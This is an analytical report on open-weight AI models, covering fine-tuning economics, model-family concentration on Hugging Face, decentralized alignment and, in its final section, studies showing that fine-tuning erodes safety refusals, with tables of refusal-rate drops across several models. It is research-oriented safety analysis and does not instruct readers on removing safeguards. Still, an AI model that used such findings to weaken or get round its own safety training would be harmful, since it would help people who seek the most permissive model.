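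The Next Web notes that the 84.7% comes from the two companies' own evaluation. The test also favours a model trained on labels from Bridgewater's investors, because it measures agreement with their judgement. That advantage is fair if the aim is to imitate them, but a high score doesn't show that their judgements are right. The researchers report similar results on other internal tasks but don't give the figures.

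### Other comparisons

A second project with Thinking Machines Lab produced a similar result on a public test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 to turn plain questions into database queries. Most of the team were at the University of Illinois, and one member also worked at Bridgewater. Their model answered 91.4% of the questions correctly for 3.5 cents each. With a majority vote over 16 attempts, it reached 92.97%, matching the human score of 92.96%. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored in the mid-80s, and the fine-tuned model cost 12% to 15% as much.

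Careful checking explains most of this success. Experts found errors in more than half of the reference answers they sampled from a widely used training set. Training on the corrected set alone brought the model to 88.6%. The team then improved the reward, which usually gives full credit to any query that returns the right result on one database. In a pilot run, about a third of the queries rewarded this way were not equivalent to the correct one. One query averaged item prices instead of order totals and got the right result only because every order in that database contained a single item.

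This is good evidence for fine-tuning but weak evidence for the argument from local knowledge, because database queries are common on the internet. The team's code and data are public, so others can check the result. But the team corrected both the training and test answers, so its model may have learned the team's way of reading ambiguous questions, which the closed models had no chance to learn.

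Researchers with no apparent link to Tinker have also found that small fine-tuned models can beat large closed ones:

- In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), a Llama model with three billion weights beat Claude Opus 4.6 at sorting documents into categories, although Opus had five worked examples in its prompt. The leads were 3.7 and 3.3 points on two sets of documents. The first set had only 400 test documents, which gives each score a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so that lead could be partly luck.
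- *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports a lead of 15 to 20 points over closed models on its main test but only 7.4 points on real documents. Compared with the same base model before training, accuracy on broad categories rose by 8.7 points, while correct use of the list of 51 subcategories rose by 29.2. Much of what the model learned was therefore to stick to the list. Software that forced a closed model to choose from the list might narrow the gap.
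- *OraclePhys* (2026) tested whether models could find the storey of a building that governs its response to a load. A model with eight billion weights, trained on about 4,000 simulated structures, beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 30 points even when Opus had 32 worked examples in its prompt. Opus did about as well as a simple formula of 30 lines. Since the training answers came from a calculation, a closed model that could run the calculation itself might not need training.

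In other comparisons, the open model did not win. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) fine-tuned open models to score essays on critical thinking. Training clearly helped, but the best fine-tuned model only matched GPT-5-mini, a small closed model, and fell short of the larger closed models. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested how well models judge suicide risk in Chinese group chats. Fine-tuning improved one small Llama model by 59 points, but in general it narrowed the gap between open models and the strongest closed ones without clearly closing it. Even the fine-tuned models did worse when researchers removed the surrounding conversation, so training did not eliminate the need for context.

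Forecasting shows the same limit. The forecasting company Mantic wrote in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* that the most successful approach in tournaments so far had been to combine an off-the-shelf model, such as GPT-5, with software that gathers relevant information. Thinking Machines Lab has since reported that fine-tuned forecasters have outperformed the leading general models. It trained Inkling itself on a large set of questions whose answers had become known. On ForecastBench, a test of predictions about real events, a pre-release version of Inkling scored 61.1 without web search and GPT-5.5 scored 59.1. With search, Inkling scored 63.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 64.7. Both gaps are small, but search added 5.6 points to GPT-5.5's score, enough to overtake Inkling.

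Fine-tuning may also come too late in training to make the best use of specialist data. A model that sees a small set of examples many times can memorize them and forget some of its general knowledge. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that mixing specialist data into a model's original training from the start worked better than saving it for fine-tuning. In subjects far from ordinary web text, a model with one billion weights trained this way beat a conventionally trained model three times its size. Few downstream developers can afford to repeat a large model's original training, so the benefit goes mostly to companies that train models from scratch.

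In each comparison that an open model won, the task had a short answer that someone could mark as right or wrong, and the developers had plenty of labelled examples. None of these studies tested long, open-ended work, such as running a research project, so they don't show whether fine-tuning would help there. The size of the base model doesn't explain which models won, because models with three and eight billion weights won some comparisons and models of similar size did not win others.

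### How strong will the base model be?

A company that gives its model's weights away needs a reason other than selling them to make the model good. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) uses game theory to study how one firm's investment in a general model depends on its deal with the firms that adapt it.

In the simplest version there are two players. A generalist, G, builds a model and a specialist, D, adapts it for one market. They first agree that G will receive a share δ of the revenue and D the rest. G then pays to bring the model to performance α₀, and D pays to raise it to α₁. Revenue equals the final performance. Costs rise with the square of the improvement, so each further gain is more expensive than the last:

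G's profit = δα₁ − c₀α₀²

D's profit = (1 − δ)α₁ − c₁(α₁ − α₀)²

The constants *c₀* and *c₁* show how expensive improvement is for each firm. Each firm invests until a little more performance would cost as much as it earns, which gives:

α₀ = δ / 2c₀

α₁ = δ / 2c₀ + (1 − δ) / 2c₁

The generalist therefore builds a stronger model when it keeps more of the revenue. If both cost constants are 0.02 and G keeps 80%, it builds a model of performance 20 and D adds 5. If they split the revenue equally, G stops at 12.5 and D adds another 12.5. Customers get a model of performance 25 either way, but the base model is much weaker under the equal split. The equal split is also more efficient, with a combined profit of 18.75 compared with 16.5, because neither firm has to pay for the most expensive improvements.

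A generalist can therefore gain by leaving some of the revenue to specialists. If specialists can improve the model at half the generalist's cost, a generalist free to set the terms would keep only two-thirds of the revenue. If it took more, the specialists would invest less, and total revenue would fall enough to leave the generalist worse off.

In this theory, however, a generalist whose share is zero invests nothing, so a company that publishes its weights and earns nothing from their use has no reason to build the model. Thinking Machines Lab gets its share indirectly, through Tinker's fees, but the Apache licence lets customers fine-tune and host Inkling elsewhere without paying the company. The theory predicts that such a company will spend less on its base model than one that can charge every user, other things being equal. Inkling trails the leading closed models, which fits this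 prediction, but it was also the company's first model, and the company had less time and money than its rivals.

Small shares can add up when many specialists use the same base model, because the generalist collects from all of them but pays to build it only once. Under the same simple cost assumptions, its investment depends on the sum of the shares, so a 2% share of each of a hundred equally large markets would support a stronger base model than an 80% share of one. This gives a company like Thinking Machines Lab a reason to build a model that is useful to many kinds of customer.

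Laufer and colleagues also sort specialists into contributors, who improve the model before selling it, free-riders, who sell it as it is, and abstainers, who do not use it. If the unmodified model would already be profitable, a specialist contributes when a little more investment would earn more than it costs, and free-rides otherwise. The general model's strength can therefore affect whether specialists adapt it.

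The simple version assumes that the specialist earns nothing without a deal, but a real specialist can download another open-weight base model for free, which weakens the generalist's bargaining position. It also assumes that a better base model is no cheaper to adapt, when in practice it can be. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), Inkling 2 Small needed 75 training steps on an investment-analysis task to match what Inkling-Small achieved in 200.

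### When retraining pays for itself

Suppose a company spends $200,000 adapting an open model. It would otherwise pay $50 per million output tokens, the list price of Claude Fable 5, and it can run the adapted model for $4.40, the list price of GLM-5.2. (A token is a word or word fragment.) The number of tokens needed to recover the cost is

$200,000 / ($50 − $4.40) ≈ 4,386 million

or about 4.4 billion. This assumes that the two models are equally good, that $4.40 covers hosting, and that both use the same number of tokens for each task. It also ignores charges for input. The lower price is realistic for a model like Inkling, which LLM Reference's *Inkling on Tinker* (2026) listed at $4.68 on release day.

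The assumption about tokens is often wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) found that Inkling 2 Small used about 150,000 output tokens per task on its index, while the closed model Claude Sonnet 5.5 used 31,000 at a medium setting. If the adapted model used 4.8 times as many tokens as the closed one, the saving per million closed-model tokens would fall from $45.60 to about $29, and the break-even point would rise to about 7 billion.

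The choice of closed model matters even more, because many jobs don't need the most expensive one. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) quotes a software founder who compares using frontier models for ordinary work to "chartering a jet to cross the street". The same reasoning supports using a cheaper closed model. If one at $10 per million tokens did the job, the company would need to process almost 36 billion tokens to recover its $200,000.

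Hosting is cheap only when the machines are heavily used. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) lists a set-up for the 4-bit version of Inkling-Small that costs $22 an hour and produces 140 tokens per second for a single user. One user running it continuously would get about half a million tokens an hour at about $44 per million, nearly the price of Fable 5. Ten simultaneous users, each getting the same speed, would bring the cost down to about $4.40 per million.

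Better accuracy can also pay for the adaptation. Bridgewater's model made 6.5 fewer mistakes per hundred documents than GPT-5.5. If each mistake cost a dollar to find and correct, those savings alone would cover a $200,000 adaptation after about 3.1 million documents.

The adapted model may not pay for itself before a newer model overtakes it. Under the original assumptions, a company that produces a billion output tokens a month would recover the $200,000 in 4.4 months, but one that produces 100 million would need 44 months. Breaking even within six months would require about 730 million tokens a month.

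Newer models soon caught up with Inkling. On 30 July, 15 days after Inkling's release, Thinking Machines Lab published the much smaller Inkling-Small, which performed about as well. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 13 for Inkling-Small, though at almost six times the cost. The hosting company Doubleword had already shut down its Inkling service on 30 October and recommended Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as a replacement. A customer with a fine-tuned copy of Inkling can keep running it or move to another host, which a customer of a discontinued closed model usually cannot do.

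Part of the $200,000 keeps its value when a new base model arrives, because the labelled examples and the grader still work and only the training has to be repeated. Training can be cheap. 凤凰网 reports that Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a model with four billion weights by itself in just over four hours for $426, reducing that model's prediction error on new data by about 15%. Larger models cost more to train, but in many projects most of the money probably goes on experts' time.

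### Objections

Closed general models may learn a specialist task before an adapted model has earned back its cost, but their progress varies by task. Bridgewater's researchers found that GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 on their tasks and was only slightly more accurate. An adapted model's lead is safest on tasks whose right answers exist only inside one organization. The lead in database queries is less secure because Zhu and colleagues published their corrected training data, which any closed developer can now use.

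Prompting may also be enough. In Bridgewater's test, better prompts improved the closed models by roughly 25 points, while the trained model beat the best of them by only 6.5 points. A prompt costs little to write and can often move to a new model the same day, so trying a good prompt first makes sense, with training worth paying for only if the remaining mistakes are expensive. They were for Bridgewater, because its investors wanted at least 80% accuracy before relying on a system in their daily work, and no prompt achieved that.

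Customers can sometimes retrain the stronger model too, because some closed developers offer retraining as a service, known as hosted fine-tuning. A strong closed model trained on Bridgewater's labels might have beaten the trained Qwen model, but the researchers do not report such a test. This is the most important gap in the evidence. Most of the comparisons set a trained open model against an untrained closed one, so they show the value of training more clearly than the value of open weights. Open weights still have practical advantages over hosted fine-tuning, because customers can choose any training method, compare hosts on price and keep the model after the provider stops supporting it. They can also keep confidential data on their own machines, although customers who use Tinker give up this advantage and have to rely on the company's promise not to train on their data.

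Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, the service it recommends. The Bridgewater study appears on its website, and Zhu and colleagues trained their model on Tinker. Independent studies found similar wins on narrow tasks, so the effect is probably not just marketing, but they cannot show how often a typical customer would succeed. Thinking Machines Lab lists customers who beat the leading models at financial judgement, hardware design and other work, but these are only the results that customers chose to disclose. A company that spent months training a model and then found that GPT-5.5 did the job better would have little reason to publish the result.

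## Who benefits when anyone can reshape a model?

Hugging Face hosted more than three million public models by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网. People download very few of them, and most new derivatives start from a handful of base models. The largest group that benefits is probably people who run open-weight models without trying to change how they behave. A smaller group, including speakers of small languages, safety researchers and some security teams, needs to retrain the weights or look inside them.

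### Many models, few ancestors

*过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, summarizes a survey Hugging Face published in the summer. The number of public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, about 2,500 a day. But 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while about 44,000 models (1.5%) accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

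Public counts include many models that hardly anyone uses, though a model with few downloads may still matter to the person who made it. They also leave out much of the commercial work, because companies have little reason to publish a model they fine-tuned on confidential data.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It relies on labels in which uploaders name the model they started from, so the trees leave out unlabeled derivatives. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's original has 18 direct children, of which five are fine-tuned versions and 13 are quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants. Some other lineages run to nearly 40 generations.

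Alibaba's Qwen family has the most derivatives. According to Constellation Research, the summer survey counted 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appearing each day. By the end of November, the Qwen total had passed 170,000. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure. The company may be counting copies on other sites, but the lower figure is safer to use.

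*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter count. It follows about 1,500 prominent language models, includes only derivatives with more than five downloads, and excludes copies that just convert a model for use on a home computer. By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that February, so 69% may be a temporary peak. The report puts Qwen's usual share since May 2025 at 40% or more, with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma at about 10% each.

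Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 when many small suppliers share a market. With Qwen's usual share of 40% and 10% each for Llama and Gemma, the index is at least 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.18. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above that level is highly concentrated. With Qwen at 69%, the index is at least about 0.48.

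The concentration of downloads has fallen and risen before. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds between June 2020 and August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads until late 2022. Then the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion attracted thousands of hobbyists, who made adapters for particular artistic styles. The share of downloads going to companies' models fell from 69% to 37%. In 2025, concentration began to rise again as DeepSeek and Qwen grew.

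Estimates of China's share of downloads differ widely. Longpre and colleagues put it at 17.1% for the year to August 2025, just above the American share of 15.8%. A more recent Hugging Face figure, reported by 龙 in the 华尔街见闻 article *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, is 41%. Chinese models became more popular in between, but the method of counting probably matters too. Longpre and colleagues credit each download to whoever uploaded the file, so a quantized copy of a Qwen model from an online volunteer group counts as international. Such groups and unaffiliated individuals made up 58% of the total.

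### Modifying a model or just running it

The derivative counts on Hugging Face include both fine-tuned models, which do something new, and quantized copies of existing models. The third-largest source of derivatives in the summer survey, after Qwen and Google, was Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning.

Longpre and colleagues found that, among the most downloaded models in 2025, quantized models made up 12.2% of downloads and models fine-tuned with adapters or similar methods made up 8.8%. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recent models. These groups decide which models an ordinary user can easily run, so they have some influence over the ecosystem even though they train very little.

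People who modify models and people who only run them also choose different ones.

| Measure | Leading model families | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New derivatives, February 2026 | Qwen 69%, Llama 11% | Lambert and Brand |
| Text processed by open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek 31.1%, Xiaomi 27.2% | Lambert and Brand |
| Downloads of models with under 10 billion weights | Qwen 44% | Lambert and Brand |
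| Downloads of models with over 250 billion weights | DeepSeek 47% | Lambert and Brand |

Llama's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero that August. The data cover only the ten busiest open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model was among them. Even so, developers kept using Llama for about a tenth of new derivatives. By contrast, people use DeepSeek's models heavily but rarely retrain them, probably because they are so large.

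Among models of known size, those with under one billion weights account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and those with over 100 billion for 1%. Some of these downloads don't reflect real use. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose automated tests keep downloading an old Meta model with 125 million weights. Download counts can also understate the use of large models, because a hosting company may download a model once and then serve it to thousands of customers.

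For people who only run open models, the main attractions are price and control. 龙 cites an estimate by the bank UBS that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way by June 2026. Companies commonly send difficult work to an expensive closed model and routine work to a cheap one, which is often open. That month, open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests passing through Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. These customers benefit because several hosts compete to run the same model and nobody can withdraw it. They don't need to retrain anything, although many depend on someone else to quantize the model.

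### Why open models reach production less often

Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers in 2026. Mozilla reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models, and 21% used only closed ones. Those three groups add up to 100%, so the percentages exclude developers who use no AI models.

Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production, meaning regular use in a real product. Mozilla blames this on a lack of good tools. Its breakdown by company size, based on 954 professional developers, shows that bigger companies get closed models into production more often than smaller companies do, but do no better with open ones. If money were the obstacle, bigger companies should have had an advantage with both.

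The 1,411 developers who answered a question about difficulties named these most often:

| Difficulty with open models | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialized support | 22% |
| Fine-tuning or customizing | 18% |
| Performance not good enough | 17% |

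Mozilla's explanation has some support, even though cost comes first on this list. Developers who had given up on open models complained about cost no more than those who had stayed, but they were more likely to name problems with running the models. This doesn't rule out a difference in quality, since a developer can find an open model good enough and still put a closed one into production because it is better. Mozilla also campaigns for open source, so a finding that the tools need work suits it better than a finding that the models are worse.

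The share of developers who mentioned fine-tuning, 18%, has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Developers who never tried fine-tuning had no difficulty to report, so the other 82% did not necessarily find it easy. This makes the survey weaker evidence about customization than about deployment.

### Small languages

Te reo Māori, the Māori language, has almost no commercial market, so large AI companies have little reason to serve its speakers well. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in New Zealand's far north that develops its own Māori speech models and uses a licence written to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them. Mozilla also describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal.

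Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 with its weights, training data and code. They trained it on text in more than a thousand languages, including Swiss German and Romansh.

Apertus shows that public institutions can build a model from scratch and let others study all of it, but its makers did not need anyone else's weights. The Māori project shows that a community may want to keep control of its data rather than make everything open. Open weights can help such a community train a model on its own machines without handing its recordings to a company.

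In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list support for small languages among the main benefits of open weights. Their employers are Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models and so has a commercial interest in openness. The general pattern on Hugging Face offers little evidence for this benefit. Laufer and colleagues found that more than 75% of the models listing any language listed English, while Chinese came second with 4.4%. Fine-tuned models usually listed fewer languages than their parents, and changes in the listed languages were overwhelmingly towards English.

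Small languages are therefore a minor part of what people do with open weights, but a Māori model is just as useful to the people it helps, however many English models there are. The language labels also don't reliably show what a model can do. Someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English customer emails will probably list only English, even if the model can still write Portuguese.

### Researchers and defenders

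Safety researchers often need access to a model's weights. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model arrives at its output, record the numbers passing between the model's layers, change some of them and watch how the answer changes. A customer who gets only text back from a closed model cannot do this. Weights also let outsiders repeat an experiment on the same model years later, check a developer's claims, and practise attacks with the same tools a real attacker would have.

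Many researchers now choose open models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that, among papers from 2026, 44.0% of those using a single model family used an open-weight one, and 87.2% of those comparing several families included at least one open-weight family. The second figure is weaker evidence of what researchers prefer, because a paper that compares many models can include an open one without relying mainly on it.

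Among papers that studied only one model family, Qwen made up half of the open-weight choices, and Chinese models, including Qwen, made up 60.5%. A result reported about language models in general may sometimes apply only to Qwen. Researchers can check this by repeating the work on another family, which is easy with open weights. Checking whether a finding also holds for the strongest closed models is harder, since only their developers can look inside them.

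Missing training data limits this research too. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. A researcher with the weights can find the part of a model that produces a biased answer, but will have difficulty finding where the bias came from without the data.

Security teams have other reasons to want open models. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can adapt them and run them on their own machines when investigating an attack. The records of a break-in can contain passwords and customer data that a company would not want to send to an outside provider. A closed model may also refuse to help, since analysing an attacker's code can look much like writing it.

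Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reports that American models broke into Hugging Face and that the company used a Chinese model in its investigation. Stan presents this as support for chief executive Clément Delangue's view that American laboratories work too much in isolation. The case illustrates the value of having a capable model at hand in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for open weights in general, because attackers can download the same model and use it with no provider watching. Which side gains more probably depends on whether defenders can fix the flaws they find faster than attackers can exploit them.

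### The argument for decentralized alignment

At present, a few companies choose AI systems' goals and values for nearly everyone. Thinking Machines Lab argues that any single place where people set an AI's values, even a well-run one, "becomes a locus of power to be captured". A government, an owner or a small group of employees who gained control of it could influence every user at once.

The company thinks the danger grows as AI does more of the work. It draws on *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who argue that governments and companies look after people partly because they need their labour and taxes. If AI could do most of the valuable work without people, those in power would have less reason to care what people want.

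Thinking Machines Lab also worries about uniformity. Each laboratory uses its current best model to produce training data for the next one and to grade its answers, so each generation's habits pass to the next, and all users get the same character. The company would prefer many AI systems, trained by people in different places, that disagree and compete. It says this requires that organizations and individuals be able to put their own values into the weights.

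The company prefers weights to prompts partly for security. If a prompt could change a model's deepest behaviour, anyone able to send the model text could attack it. With training, only the person who holds the weights can make such changes. This is a good argument for protecting a model's owner, but it does nothing to protect other people from an owner with bad intentions. The company admits that the power to shape a model is also the power to "shape it for ill", and says it is researching ways to make models safer without taking ownership away from users.

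### How much variety is there?

Decentralized alignment requires derivatives to differ in their values, but the evidence so far suggests that they mostly change in similar ways. Laufer and colleagues compared the labels on related models, such as their licence, language and task. On average, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Unrelated changes should have made them resemble each other less, so developers seem to face the same pressures and make many of the same changes.

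Labels don't record a model's values, so this result is only indirect evidence. But most fine-tuning has a narrow purpose. A company that trains Qwen to sort invoices leaves the model's views on politics, honesty or risk roughly as Alibaba made them, unless the training changes them by accident. Derivatives can therefore show the same uniformity that Thinking Machines Lab dislikes in successive closed models. Interconnects, the newsletter where Lambert and Brand work, found that fine-tuning became more concentrated in 2025 even though many more companies released open models. Its *8 plots that explain the state of open models* lists Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek as the five organizations with a growing share.

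A shared base model can spread its faults as well as its values. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few base models support many applications, one bias or security flaw can make them all fail together. (Safety flaws can also pass from a base model to its derivatives, or appear during fine-tuning.)

Even so, an open base model is harder to capture than a closed one. Someone who took control of a closed developer could change the model on its servers for every customer. If they took control of Alibaba instead, they could change the next Qwen but not the copies people already have, so users could compare the two versions and refuse to switch. Users are protected because the developer can't change existing copies, but this also makes a dangerous release impossible to undo.

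It is also unclear whose values decentralization would serve. Retraining the largest models takes expensive hardware, so companies and governments are best able to do it. When a company has its own model, its employees and customers get the company's values instead of the laboratory's. That may be an improvement if people can choose between companies, but it doesn't give each person a say. It also doesn't solve the problem that Drago and Laine describe, because an employer with its own well-trained model may need fewer workers too. Thinking Machines Lab answers that useful knowledge keeps changing and that AI will keep needing people to supply it, but this is a prediction about the economy, and open weights cannot guarantee that it will come true.

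### A shared minimum of safety

If many developers set their own limits, people who want to do harm can look for the most permissive model. Suppose that each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of releasing a model that will help with some harmful task. The probability that at least one such model exists is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 1% chance of releasing a permissive model, the chance that at least one of a hundred developers does so is 63%. Real developers are not independent, and a permissive model is dangerous only if it is also capable enough, but having more varied developers still raises the risk of harms that take only one bad model.

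Variety does reduce the risk of harms that require most models to fail at once, such as one group steering what a whole population reads, as long as the models are independent. If each of a hundred independent developers had a 1% chance of falling under that group's control, the chance of all of them doing so would be practically zero. But when 69% of new derivatives come from one family, counting them overstates how independent they are.

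The case for decentralized alignment is much stronger for contested values than for catastrophic misuse. People reasonably disagree about religion, politics and how blunt an assistant should be, and a single company has no special authority to decide for them. But few people would defend a right to a model that helps make a biological weapon. A developer could set a few firm limits and leave everything else to users, but with open weights those limits last only if users cannot train them away.

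Supporters of closed models add that a central developer can answer for what it does. It can see how people use its model and correct a fault for everyone, and a court or regulator knows whom to approach. Tse and colleagues, who favour openness, accept that open-weight models can spread beyond any central point of accountability. Documentation also gets thinner with each generation of derivatives, which may make it hard to find out who changed a model and why. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's description is about twice as long as its derivative's, and that about 30% of derivatives have descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

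Accountability depends on outsiders having enough information and power to enforce it. Customers of a closed model cannot inspect its weights and often must rely on the developer's account of what went wrong. If a government gained control of the developer, the regulator might be complicit in any abuse. Central accountability is a good reason to prefer closed models while courts, regulators and the press work well. Thinking Machines Lab worries mostly about what would happen if those institutions stopped working.

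### From one dependence to another

Critics of open release also argue that it just replaces one small group of suppliers with another, and the figures partly support them. Chinese developers' share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand, while the European share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open releases with over 100 billion weights were Chinese models that someone had fine-tuned, quantized or converted for particular chips. The main American originals of that size were Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. The count probably exaggerates how much American work depends on Chinese models, because Nvidia and AMD publish many conversions to promote their chips, but there is still a shortage of American originals.

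Delangue and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have both warned companies against relying on a single AI supplier. Delangue argues that a technology company should not hand its core abilities to a closed service it cannot control. Both men have a commercial interest in this advice, since Hugging Face hosts open models and Microsoft rents out the computers that run them. But a customer of a closed model can lose access at any time, whereas a company that has downloaded a Qwen model can keep running it whatever Alibaba does. The company cannot make the next Qwen itself, however, so if Alibaba stopped publishing weights, the company's model would still work but would slowly fall behind newer ones.

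Developers have changed suppliers before. In under three years, the lead passed from France's Mistral, whose models accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, to America's Meta, with 44% in August 2024, and then to China's Qwen. People disappointed by Meta's later models could switch to Qwen and repeat only the training, using the examples they already had. Because the leader can lose its position this quickly, the market is less worrying than its concentration at any one moment suggests.

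Users can switch only if there are alternatives, however, and these vary by model size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, about six times as many as any other model with between 100 and 250 billion weights. Qwen is much stronger among small models, which are the easiest to modify. Nvidia, Ai2 and IBM together had about 54 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, compared with 942 million for Qwen over its lifetime.

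Open weights therefore reduce a customer's dependence on a supplier's permission more than its dependence on the supplier's skill. To rely less on the supplier's skill, a customer needs people who know how to train a base model, and the data, code and computers to do it. Switzerland has some of this in Apertus, whose makers can train a successor without waiting for Alibaba or Meta. A country or company that only fine-tunes other people's models learns useful things about its own tasks, but it still depends on others to keep giving away strong base models.

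## What happens to a model's safeguards when others retrain it?

Retraining often weakens a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless, and anyone who has the weights can remove that tendency on purpose. Open-weight safeguards consist mostly of this trained tendency, because downstream developers can leave out any filter that comes with the model. Harm can arise in three ways: a well-meaning developer accidentally weakens the safety training, someone removes it deliberately, or a derivative model inherits a flaw from its base model.

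### Accidental loss

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They took two models that refused nearly all harmful requests, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fine-tuned them with one pass through popular collections of ordinary questions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

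| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Retraining Llama-2 on the Alpaca dataset raised its harmful answers from one in 330 to about 53 in 330. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning drew harmful answers more often than others. Training in larger steps generally weakened the safeguards further. Adding 250 examples of safe behaviour to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better.

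Newer models show the same problem, though unevenly. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four of them on up to five kinds of harmless data and averaged the refusal rates from seven safety tests. The average fell in 15 of 16 combinations of model and data. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Base model | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
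|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. Every model lost at least 26 points after training on general instructions from the same Dolly collection as in 2023, perhaps because such data teach a model to answer whatever it is asked. But the subject of the data is a poor predictor of the loss by itself, since the smaller Llama model lost 64.5 points after training on code and Qwen lost almost none.

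### Medicine and finance

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests while barely changing how well it does its intended task, so a developer who tests only the task can miss the change. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion weights on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

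Other medical studies mostly agree. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test that pressures a model over several turns of conversation, gave Qwen3-8B a safety score of 5.60 and its medical derivative 4.50. The drop was larger for a model four times the size. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found a medical derivative of Qwen3-8B worse than its parent on every safety measure, including equal treatment of demographic groups. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), fine-tuning raised one Qwen model's share of unsafe answers from 20.7% to 26.9%, while a medical version of Llama became only slightly less safe.

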